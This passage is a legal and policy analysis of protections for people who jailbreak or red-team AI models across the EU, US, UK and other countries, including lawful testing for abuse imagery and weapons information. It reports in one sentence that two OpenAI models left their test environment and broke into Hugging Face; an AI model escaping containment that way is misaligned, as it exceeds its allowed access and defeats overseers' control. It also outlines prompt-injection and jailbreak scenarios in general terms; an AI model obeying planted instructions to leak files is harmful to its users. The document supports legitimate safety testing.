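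These auditors have authorised access, so they have little need for a safe harbour to cover it, and they can inspect internal controls that outsiders cannot see. But they check compliance, and the Act does not require them to attack the model. An auditor might confirm that a company filters questions about weapons without discovering that the filter fails in Portuguese. An independent tester could discover that quickly, but would have no right to see the company's records and no protection under the Act.

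### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Federal proposals also rely mostly on evaluators whom the government or the companies select. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, describes a new Commerce Department official who would license and oversee "independent verification organizations". According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether these organizations were still independent of the AI industry.

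A licence gives an organisation official standing, which could make its findings harder for a developer to dismiss, but it does not help people who lack one. The July bill also gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, as Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

That version would also have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. It is debatable whether this would have blocked a state safe harbour, since a law that protects testers from lawsuits may not count as a law about audits. The question is less urgent now, as Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports this change and says that none of the three main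 proposals now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

The other two are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators would have a legal basis for their work that independent testers lack. None of the three proposals has become law, and it is unclear whether any of them would protect someone who tests a model uninvited.

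The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These auditors will work for the companies they examine, and hiring them does not oblige a company to waive its terms for anyone else.

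Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House bill would have NIST and the Energy Department set up centres to evaluate AI models and organise a hackathon to test them publicly. Participants would presumably have permission to attack the models provided, but they would need permission again to check a flaw on the company's commercial chatbot afterwards.

### Whom legislators protect instead

Legislators have been more willing to protect people inside AI companies than outside testers. California, Illinois and Connecticut restrict retaliation against employees who work on serious AI risks and report a danger. California's protection is especially strong in court because, once an employee shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Under a similar rule for testers, a company that closed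 a tester's account just after they published criticism would have to prove that it had another reason.

California's new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Other employees may still be protected under the state's general whistleblower law, but both laws protect people from their employers, so they don't help independent testers, who have no employer.

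Texas has a safe harbour for organisations that discover through an internal review that they have broken the state's AI law. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* explains that such an organisation can avoid prosecution if its risk management substantially follows NIST's framework or another recognised standard. This gives companies a reason to look for their own violations. The rule gives no equivalent protection to an outsider who finds a violation, even one the company missed.

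Texas and Utah also have regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under lighter rules, and Connecticut is to plan one. These programmes protect the company offering the product, but not outsiders who want to test it.

Safe harbours for developers can harm the public more than safe harbours for testers. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, warned California against safe harbours that limit developers' ordinary liability for harm, calling them a risky bet under uncertainty. Such a safe harbour may leave an injured person with nobody to sue. A safe harbour for testers can avoid this by waiving only the developer's claims against the tester.

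Companies that share safety information may also gain protection from antitrust law. This law restricts agreements between competitors, which could make them hesitate to warn each other about dangerous flaws or agree to delay a release. In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio proposed an exemption in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The exemption would let companies exchange information in good faith, solely to address certain AI security risks. They could also agree to delay a release if they first notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission.

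*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported legislation to stop antitrust law from deterring cooperation on AI security. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that states could permit cooperation on AI safety without waiting for Congress.

Latta's exemption could help testers indirectly. If someone reported a jailbreak that helped users build chemical weapons, the company that received the report could warn its competitors with less fear of an antitrust case. The exemption would not cover warnings about a chatbot that discriminates against some job applicants, because the amendment is limited to dangers like weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI. Each company could still sue the person who found the jailbreak.

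The amendment also poses some risk to testers. It would let companies share information about systematic querying meant to copy a model, if the copying could create one of those dangers or benefit a hostile state. Someone measuring how often a jailbreak works also sends large numbers of similar prompts, and companies could mistake this for copying. The exemption does not permit boycotts, so companies that agreed with each other to ban a tester could still face an antitrust claim.

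The amendment shows that drafters can write a usable good-faith test for AI safety work. It lists the purposes that qualify, including "identifying, evaluating, testing", and requires anyone claiming the exemption to prove that they acted in good faith and only for those purposes. Legislators who trust courts to judge whether competing AI companies acted in good faith would find it hard to argue that courts cannot do the same for researchers.

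## What protection do Europe, Britain and other countries give?

The European Union has an official promise of protection specifically for people who test AI models, and most leading American developers have signed it. However, it seems to cover only testers the companies have chosen. Belgium and Portugal protect anyone who meets the conditions in their hacking laws, but these laws are about security holes, and it is often unclear whether a jailbreak counts as one.

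### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most advanced general-purpose models, meaning risks large enough to affect public safety or society as a whole. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps companies can take to show they comply. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to its most capable model on the market. The evaluators also get access to the model's written reasoning, where it exists, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company can skip this if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that has already passed the required checks.

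The company also promises not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. This combines the two promises that Longpre and colleagues proposed, since closing an account in response to a test is clearly technical retaliation.

The promise has five conditions. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission. They must not deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security. They must not deliberately access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law, and if they come across such data, they may collect only what they need, must not spread it, and must delete it as soon as legally feasible. They must not use their findings to threaten anyone, although publishing on a timetable agreed beforehand does not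 count as a threat. They must also follow the company's public disclosure procedure.

That procedure must not let the company delay publication by more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, or about six weeks, compared with OpenAI's 90 days. The company can take longer in exceptional cases, for example if publishing would materially increase a systemic risk. A jailbreak that helps people build biological weapons would probably qualify. The code does not name anyone outside the company to decide when the danger has passed.

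It is less clear who can rely on the promise. The code defines "independent external" to cover any person or organisation that does not depend on the company and is free to reach its own conclusions, which could include a freelance journalist as well as a university. But the promise refers to "the independent external evaluators" just after the rules on selecting evaluators and giving them access, so it is most naturally read as protecting only the people the company selected. The researcher in Lisbon, who tests from an ordinary account, could argue for a broader reading because, by its own terms, the code should be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Relying on that argument would be unwise, and it would be safer to apply to the company, which must publish its selection criteria.

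Selected evaluators do not have to show that a jailbreak is a security flaw. The code requires companies to examine four specific risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also directs them to consider other areas, including discrimination, when they look for systemic risks. The journalist who tested a chatbot with invented CVs might therefore persuade a company that the project belongs in its programme, though a tester interested in almond recipes probably would not.

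Companies must also have qualified outsiders evaluate a new model before release, unless the model is no riskier than earlier ones or the company searched early and could not find anyone suitable. The code's rules on this testing do not repeat the promise about retaliation, so these evaluators would be wise to have it written into their contracts.

### Who has signed and who enforces the code

The first 26 or so companies signed the code in the summer of 2025 (Kroet, 2025). The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the promise to evaluators.

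Meta declined to sign the EU code of practice, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission's list of signatories also omits Midjourney, which has a record of suspending researchers, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot. Companies that have not signed must show that they comply with the AI Act in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but they have not promised evaluators anything.

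Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the office can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These powers apply to breaches of the Act, and the code is only a voluntary way to show compliance. If a company broke its promise by suing an evaluator, the Commission would still have to connect the lawsuit to a legal duty, such as the duty to assess systemic risks. Breaking the promise could still hurt the company, because Bertuzzi reports that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and a company that ignored parts of the code would have a weaker claim to such treatment.

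The AI Office has started cautiously. The European Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance, and an official told Tech Policy Press that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue". The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a response to incidents at AI companies as the first real test of the rules. That test has little to do with how those companies treat evaluators.

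Officials may not learn of a dispute over an evaluator's account. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It adds that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The article also describes a channel through which any person or organisation can report suspected violations to the AI Office. An evaluator who lost access after criticising a model could use it, but a complaint does not give the evaluator a right to have the account restored.

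Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in its first months will affect whether companies take the code seriously or treat it as symbolic. This matters especially to evaluators, because the code gives them no court or tribunal in which to enforce the promise themselves.

### What EU law leaves to national governments

The AI Act does not determine whether a test is a crime. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish people who deliberately break through a security measure to enter a system "without right", except in minor cases. Access is without right if neither the owner nor national law permits it, so a country can protect researchers by passing a law that permits their work.

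The directive's preamble adds that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not by itself be a crime. This would help someone who had only jailbroken a chatbot from their own account. But the preamble guides courts and, unlike the articles, does not bind them, and a country can punish more conduct than the directive requires.

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, a general cybersecurity law, requires each country to appoint a team to act as a trusted intermediary between people who find security flaws and the companies concerned. Countries must also let people report flaws anonymously if they ask. The directive does not protect these people from prosecution, but its preamble encourages countries to adopt guidelines on not prosecuting security researchers and to exempt them from civil liability.

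NIS2 defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a digital product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. Under EU law, a cyber threat includes actions that could harm a system's users or other people, as well as damage to the system itself. This is broad enough to make some safety flaws count as vulnerabilities:

- If text planted on a website can hijack an AI agent and make it leak a customer's files, the flaw clearly qualifies.
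- If a jailbreak gets a chatbot to write malware, a tester can argue that criminals could exploit this weakness to harm other people. A company could reply that its service is working normally and that the threat is to someone else's computer.
- If a chatbot gives almond recipes to people with nut allergies or ranks job applicants by ethnicity, it may do serious harm, but nobody is exploiting anything. These flaws probably do not qualify.

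### Belgium and Portugal

Belgium was one of the first countries to let people look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission. Its protection took effect in February 2023 and is now part of the April 2024 law that implements NIS2. People who meet the conditions do not commit certain offences, including hacking and unlawful interception. They must act without intent to defraud or cause harm, and do no more than is necessary and proportionate to check that the vulnerability exists. They must send a brief notice to both the responsible organisation and Belgium's cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of the discovery, and a full report within 72 hours. They also need the centre's agreement before publishing anything about the vulnerability.

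These rules don't suit AI testing well. A prosecutor could argue that a tester who repeated a jailbreak to measure how often it works had done more than necessary. A tester who studies many models for months might also find it hard to say when the 24 hours began.

Portugal's decree-law of December 2025 requires testers to report immediately and delete the data they obtained, and it adds other conditions. Their only purpose must be to find vulnerabilities that they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. They must not seek financial gain beyond their normal pay, interrupt a service, or alter or delete the system's data. They must report to the system's owner, to anyone responsible for personal data affected by the flaw, and to the national cybersecurity centre. They must also follow data protection law and avoid certain techniques, including overloading a system, stealing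 passwords, and phishing and other social engineering.

Social engineering usually means tricking people, so the ban does not obviously cover a tester who tells a chatbot that they are a nurse. The data protection condition is a bigger problem for the researcher in Lisbon, whose logs contain personal data. If the model reveals a real person's data, the researcher has a good argument that this is a vulnerability, but they could lose the exemption by keeping that data without a lawful reason. If they also got the model to produce instructions for a weapon, the exemption would depend on whether a Portuguese court interpreted "vulnerability" broadly.

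The exemption removes criminal liability for unlawful access and interception, so the researcher may not need it for most of the test. It matters mainly if a jailbreak reaches another customer's files or something else the company keeps closed.

### The Netherlands and Germany

The Dutch approach relies on prosecutors. Under a policy letter that the Public Prosecution Service issued in December 2020, they start from the organisation's disclosure policy, if it has one, and consider whether the person acted in an important public interest, whether they did more than was necessary, and whether they could have achieved the same result less intrusively.

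The politician Henk Krol logged in to a medical laboratory's system to expose its poor password security, and in 2013 a court fined him €750. The court accepted that revealing the problem was in the public interest, but found that Krol had gone further than necessary by opening and printing patients' records.

These questions suit safety flaws better than a strict definition of vulnerability does. Finding out whether a chatbot helps people make weapons is clearly in the public interest, and prompting it may be the least intrusive way to find out. However, the letter was written for people who report weaknesses in computer systems, so prosecutors would first have to agree to treat the jailbreak as such a weakness. The company could still sue, as it could under the American prosecutors' policy.

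Germany has no such exemption for testers, and in January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for hacking. While working on a customer's problem, the programmer had found a password stored in readable form in a company's software and used it to open a database, which turned out to expose many other people's data.

In November 2024, Germany's Justice Ministry published a draft reform of the criminal code. Under the draft, access would not count as unauthorised if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it to someone who could act on it, such as the system's operator, the software's manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office. The access would also have to be necessary to find the flaw. The governing coalition collapsed that month, and parliament did not pass the draft before the election in February 2025. The next coalition promised legal certainty for security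 research in its founding agreement.

The draft would protect a tester only if the flaw was a security risk in an IT system, so it fits bias or dangerous advice poorly. But Germany's main hacking offence is also narrow. It covers overcoming special protection to get access to data not meant for the person. A new answer that a chatbot writes for the tester hardly fits, but hidden instructions or another user's conversation might. German law therefore creates the most risk when a jailbreak resembles traditional hacking, which is also when the draft would help.

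### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer to gain access to programs or data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if nobody entitled to control it has consented. NCC Group, a security company that supports reform, calls this a blanket ban on unauthorised access "irrespective of intent or motive". A researcher who enters a hospital's system without permission to warn it about a flaw therefore commits the same offence as someone who was merely curious, though a prosecutor may decide not to charge the researcher.

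Consent to use a chatbot may not cover everything a jailbreak can reach. In 1999, Britain's highest court held that an American Express employee who was allowed to view some customers' accounts could be guilty of unauthorised access for looking at others, because permission to see some data does not extend to other data. A tester who gets a chatbot to write malware is therefore in a stronger legal position than one whose jailbreak opens a stranger's files, as is also the case under American hacking law.

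The number of prompts a tester sends can also matter. A separate offence covers anyone who acts without authorisation and either intends to impair a computer or is reckless about whether they will. In 2006, the High Court ruled that a company that accepts emails has not consented to receiving millions of them from someone trying to disrupt its system. A tester who runs a thousand agents against a chatbot could face a similar argument.

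Campaigners have been asking for a defence since January 2020, according to a timeline by Computer Weekly. The CyberUp Campaign, which represents parts of the security industry, reproduced one proposed amendment. It would have protected people who proved that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or were justified in the public interest. The public interest part did not mention security, so it could have covered a jailbreak that exposed dangerous medical advice. But testers would have had to guess what a court would consider justified.

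In December 2025, Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was looking at a statutory defence that would let researchers "spot and share vulnerabilities", Computer Weekly reported. Two opposition MPs proposed amendments to another cybersecurity bill that would have made the government review the Act. They withdrew them in February 2026 after ministers gave assurances about the government's plans, according to the CyberUp Campaign. In May, the government included the reform in its proposed National Security Bill, The Record reported.

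People briefed on the plans then described a much narrower defence. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that it would apply only to scanning systems connected to the internet. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, so they could not check whether it was real or how serious it was. They would have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, and they could not delegate the work to junior colleagues. Officials estimate that about 300 people have this accreditation, or 0.4% of the country's nearly 70,000 security professionals.

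A tester who jailbreaks a chatbot would not meet the first condition, because talking to a chatbot is not scanning. Even if the defence covered AI models, the duty to stop would prevent testers from repeating a jailbreak to see how reliably it works. The plans also did not address whether an accredited researcher who used an AI agent would still count as carrying out the test personally.

The government is concerned that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. The industry replies that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have not reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals. The comparison is fair for Belgium but makes German law look more protective than it is, since a German court convicted the programmer in Jülich. The lack of reported difficulty is also weak evidence, especially for protections as recent as Belgium's.

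The government repeated its promise on 9 December 2026 in its National Cyber Action Plan. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026) announced a legal defence "so cyber security companies can test organisations' defences without fear of prosecution". Martin, in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*, notes that the plan does not specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply. Companies hired to test an organisation's defences already have its permission, so the legal defence would achieve little unless it also covered uninvited testing. No such defence is in force as of December, and Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, described the National Security Bill as "forthcoming" on 3 December. Britain deals separately with testing AI models for child abuse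 imagery.

Until the law changes, researchers must rely on prosecutors to be reasonable. One researcher told a senior police officer about accessing a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups told The Record that a business cannot get insurance or instruct its staff on the basis of such assurances.

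### India and Japan

Neither India nor Japan has a safe harbour for AI testers, but the wording of their hacking laws offers some protection. Under India's Information Technology Act of 2000, anyone who accesses a computer without the owner's permission is liable to pay compensation, but commits a crime only if they act dishonestly or fraudulently. A good-faith tester therefore has an argument against a criminal charge, whether the flaw concerns security or safety. The argument is weaker if the tester signed up under a false name, and the company can still seek compensation.

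Japan's 1999 law on unauthorised computer access mainly concerns people who get past an access control by entering someone else's password or exploiting a security hole. A jailbreak typed from the tester's own account seems to fall outside it, for much the same reason that the US Copyright Office did not consider chatbot safeguards to be digital locks. In 2018, Japan's parliament allowed a public research institute to try weak passwords on other people's internet-connected devices so that the owners could be warned. That exemption covers only that institute and that kind of test, so it does not help independent testers.

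### A right to data instead of a shield

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to obtain data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can request internal data, such as information about how a platform recommends posts, if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU or the platform's efforts to reduce them.

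A national regulator decides who qualifies. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must request only the data they need and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

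Article 40 can require a platform to hand over records. A safe harbour cannot do this, so even a tester with full protection from lawsuits can see only a chatbot's outputs. Unlike the EU code of practice, Article 40 also does not let the company choose the researchers. A separate rule gives researchers, including those at non-profit organisations outside universities, access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

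The right to data under Article 40 has two large gaps for AI testing. It applies only to designated services, so a chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it or if it forms part of a designated platform. It also doesn't give researchers permission to attack a system, which jailbreakers need. A researcher could use Article 40 to ask a platform how often its built-in chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice, but the request would not authorise them to provoke such advice or protect their account if they did.

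The table compares these provisions. The last column assumes that the jailbreak gets a model to produce dangerous information without exposing anyone's data or breaking into a system.

| Provision | Status | Who can use it? | Main conditions | Would the jailbreak qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; signed by most leading US developers, but not Meta | Independent evaluators, probably only those the company selects | Avoid disruption and public danger, protect user data, follow the disclosure procedure | Yes, if it concerns a systemic risk |
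| Belgium | In force since 2023 | Anyone | Report within 24 and 72 hours, do only what is necessary, get agreement to publish | Arguable |
| Portugal | Adopted in December 2025 | Anyone | Report immediately, seek no extra gain, avoid banned techniques, delete data | Arguable |
| Netherlands | Prosecutors' policy from 2020 | Anyone | Act in the public interest by necessary and least intrusive means | Arguable, with a good case on public interest |
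| Germany | Draft from 2024 | Anyone who intends to report the flaw | Access must be necessary to find a security flaw | Probably not, but it may not be a crime anyway |
| Britain | Promised; no defence in force | About 300 accredited people, under the plans reported in May 2026 | Only scan, stop on finding a flaw, do the work personally | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | In force | Approved researchers; some others for public data | Be independent, keep data secure, publish results | No, because it gives access to data |

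## How can testers lawfully handle criminal material?

Most safe harbours protect testers from the company whose model they test, or from hacking law. They do not help someone who wants to check whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse imagery, because making or possessing such imagery is a crime. American federal law has no general exception for safety testing. Britain has passed a law that lets ministers create one, but only for testers they authorise in advance.

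### Why a company's permission is not enough

A company can waive its terms of service and authorise access to its computers because those rules exist largely for its own benefit. It cannot waive the laws on abuse imagery, which exist to protect children. A contractor who tests a model at the developer's request can therefore commit the same offence as an outsider with a free account, and the developer may be liable for making the request.

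Delaying publication doesn't solve the problem either. A tester who gets a chatbot to write malware can keep it private until the company fixes the flaw. But Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt write in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that with abuse imagery, "the harm is done as soon as the content is created". This is debatable if the image shows no real child and software deletes it before anyone sees it. But image models can reproduce the faces of real children, including past victims, and a tester cannot be sure in advance what a model will generate.

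### What American law allows

US federal law makes it a crime to produce, receive, distribute or possess sexually explicit images of children. This includes computer-generated images that look just like photographs of a real child, and pictures that someone has altered to show an identifiable child. A separate statute covers obscene images of children, including drawings.

The Constitution limits these laws. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban because it covered images that were neither obscene nor made using real children. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-made images at home, and prosecutors appealed. The ruling would do little to protect a tester, because the judge let the charge of producing the images stand.

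A narrow defence to possession suits someone who comes across an image by accident. The person must have had fewer than three images, promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, and not let anyone else see them. Someone measuring how often a safeguard fails could reach three images within minutes, and would lose the defence by showing the developer the evidence. The defence does not cover producing an image.

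Online services that learn of apparent child sexual abuse imagery must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. They must also preserve the material for a year. The law gives them some protection for reporting and storing it, but not for making more of it in tests. An outside tester who gets a hosted model to produce such an image could therefore be the subject of the company's report. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research would not protect the tester, because it covers only the main hacking statute.

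### What developers do instead

Developers can look for indirect evidence. They can test separately whether a model will produce sexual images of adults and whether it will produce ordinary pictures of children, and treat a model that does both as a risk. They can also check whether a filter blocks a prohibited request without connecting the filter to the image model. These methods avoid creating illegal images, but the developer still won't know how the complete system would respond to a determined offender.

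Tech Coalition's industry guidance, *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, advises testers to imitate how offenders misuse systems "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". Testers of image generators often cannot do this without breaking the law.

Another approach is to clean training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that offenders make many of these images with open-source models trained on data that included images of real abuse. Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* covers work by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who documented such material in a major training dataset. The dataset was LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of links to images.

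Thiel's work shows how researchers can study criminal material without looking at it. His team used software that compares an image's digital fingerprint, or hash, with the hashes of images that experts have confirmed as illegal. A Canadian child protection centre then helped to verify the matches. Developers can screen their own data in a similar way. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed, offers a list of more than three million hashes, according to the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*.

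Hash lists find only images that someone has already identified, so they miss new ones. Even a clean dataset may not be enough, because a model can combine things it learned from different lawful images. Developers would still need to test the finished model.

### Proposals in Congress

In 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which would have NIST write voluntary guidance on screening training datasets for abuse imagery and would limit the liability of developers who follow it. This could reassure a company afraid of what it might find in its own data, but it would not protect anyone who prompts a model to make a new image.

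Researchers at Stanford have asked Congress for a safe harbour for that kind of testing. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow there, made the case again in the New York Times after people used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children. According to Newser, she wanted immediate hearings and a national law to protect AI developers who test their models responsibly. She compared this to cybersecurity, where the Justice Department's policy came only after major Russian hacks.

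The Pixel Envy blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law deters useful testing but doubts that xAI is very interested in making its model safer. A safe harbour would at least stop companies from using the law as an excuse, but it might do little for outside testers, since Pfefferkorn's argument mainly concerns companies testing their own models.

Congress does not appear to have passed either measure. A state could exempt testing from its own laws on abuse imagery, but federal law would still apply to the tester.

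### Britain's authorised testers

*Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) examines how American and British law differ on AI-made images. In Britain it is a crime to make or possess an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child, meaning any image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. Another offence covers possession of images such as drawings. In 2000 the High Court accepted that genuine research could be a legitimate reason for possessing indecent photographs of children, but held that this defence did not apply to making them.

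According to the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the law either blocks AI companies from testing for abuse imagery or exposes them to significant legal risk, so they cannot identify when their safeguards fail or verify that a repair has worked.

The Crime and Policing Bill originally let ministers authorise tests only to investigate tools for generating abuse imagery. In November 2025 the government replaced this with a broader power that covers any technology that might produce such material. It also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent.

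The bill became law on 29 April 2026 (SHLA, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026), and its testing power took effect on 29 June (*Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). However, testers have no defence under the Act until ministers write regulations, get both Houses of Parliament to approve them, and then authorise the tester. There is no public sign that ministers have taken these steps, so a company relying on the scheme today would still be breaking the law.

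The Act lets ministers authorise any "persons" without specifying qualifications. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the government's announcement, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as likely candidates. According to the Home Office memorandum, ministers could also authorise their own officials. The Act does not exclude universities or freelance testers, but official statements mostly refer to organisations, and ministers seem unlikely to authorise someone who works alone from home.

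Most of the safeguards have yet to be written. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design rules on protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks and supporting testers. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the Lords that testers would face "strict mandatory operational safeguards".

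Ministers will have a lot of discretion, because Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on who gets authorised. The Act does not require ministers to publish the names of authorised testers or explain why they turned someone down, though the regulations could. Ministers can also charge fees to recover their costs, so a charity might have to pay to test a company's product.

The defence can cover distributing and showing abuse images as well as making them, so an authorised charity could share its evidence with the developer if the conditions of its authorisation allow this. It can also cover a new offence, not yet in force in August 2026, of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for generating abuse images. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) says the offence targets offenders who optimise models to generate such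 images, not AI developers. A researcher who retrained an open-weight model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed might still need the defence.

The defence does not cover offences under the Computer Misuse Act, and it does not affect contracts. If the IWF wanted to jailbreak a company's image generator, the government's authorisation would cover the images, but the IWF would still need the company's permission for the jailbreak. Either the company or the government could therefore prevent an outside test.

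### Should testing be compulsory?

The main criticism of the British scheme is that companies can ignore it. Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) reproduces a debate in which Baroness Kidron called it "permission, not obligation". Her proposed amendment would have required online services to assess whether people could use them to create abuse imagery, report any risks they identified to Ofcom, the communications regulator, within 48 hours, and reduce those risks within 14 days. The National Crime Agency would have overseen companies outside the Online Safety Act, the main British law on harmful online content.

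Kidron's supporters argued that banning tools built specifically for abuse imagery would leave general-purpose models untouched, even though people can jailbreak those to make such imagery. One peer added that a legal duty to assess the risk would make it easier for victims' parents to sue. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) also wants compulsory testing before release. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* cites a poll in which 78% of British adults agreed that companies should have to test for AI-related harms before releasing a product. That suggests broad public support, but the poll question did not cover what the tests should involve.

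Lord Hanson replied that the amendment would duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty. He said the government was extending that Act to more chatbots, and that the new defence would help companies meet their existing duties to assess risks. Kidron answered that officials could not assure her that the extension would cover generative models in general. Lord Davies of Gower, a Conservative, asked what standard companies would have to meet and what would happen if an assessment was superficial, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

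Davies identified a real weakness, because a company could satisfy a vague duty with a few easy tests. That is a reason to write a standard, not to leave testing voluntary. Kidron has the stronger argument about incentives, since the companies that care least about safety are the least likely to apply for authorisation. But the regulations should come before the duty. Until ministers finish them, a company required to test thoroughly would have to choose between breaking the duty and committing a crime.

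It is harder to say how much abuse better testing would prevent. The IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-made abuse imagery in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024, but it found fewer images and videos (5,560, down from 6,459). The number of videos rose steeply, to 3,443 in all of 2025. These figures show that offenders use AI, but not which models. Testing might make a commercial service harder to misuse, but it could not fix a model that an offender has already downloaded and retrained.

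### Information about weapons

Sharing instructions for building weapons can also be illegal, but whether it is depends more on what the information is and who receives it. The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as restricted from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. In 1979 the government used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb by a journalist who said he had relied on public sources. It dropped the case after others published similar information. The courts therefore never settled whether the law can restrict what private people work out for themselves, and it is unclear how it would apply to a chatbot's answer.

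Testers could also break export law, because giving controlled technical information to a foreign citizen can count as an export even if both people are in the same American laboratory. Public information is generally exempt, but a tester may not know whether a model's output repeats a published paper or is new.

In Britain, it is a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. The new testing defence does not cover this offence. However, the law recognises that academic research and journalism can be reasonable excuses, so a tester who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb can try to justify the work afterwards. A tester who had generated abuse imagery could not count on such a defence.

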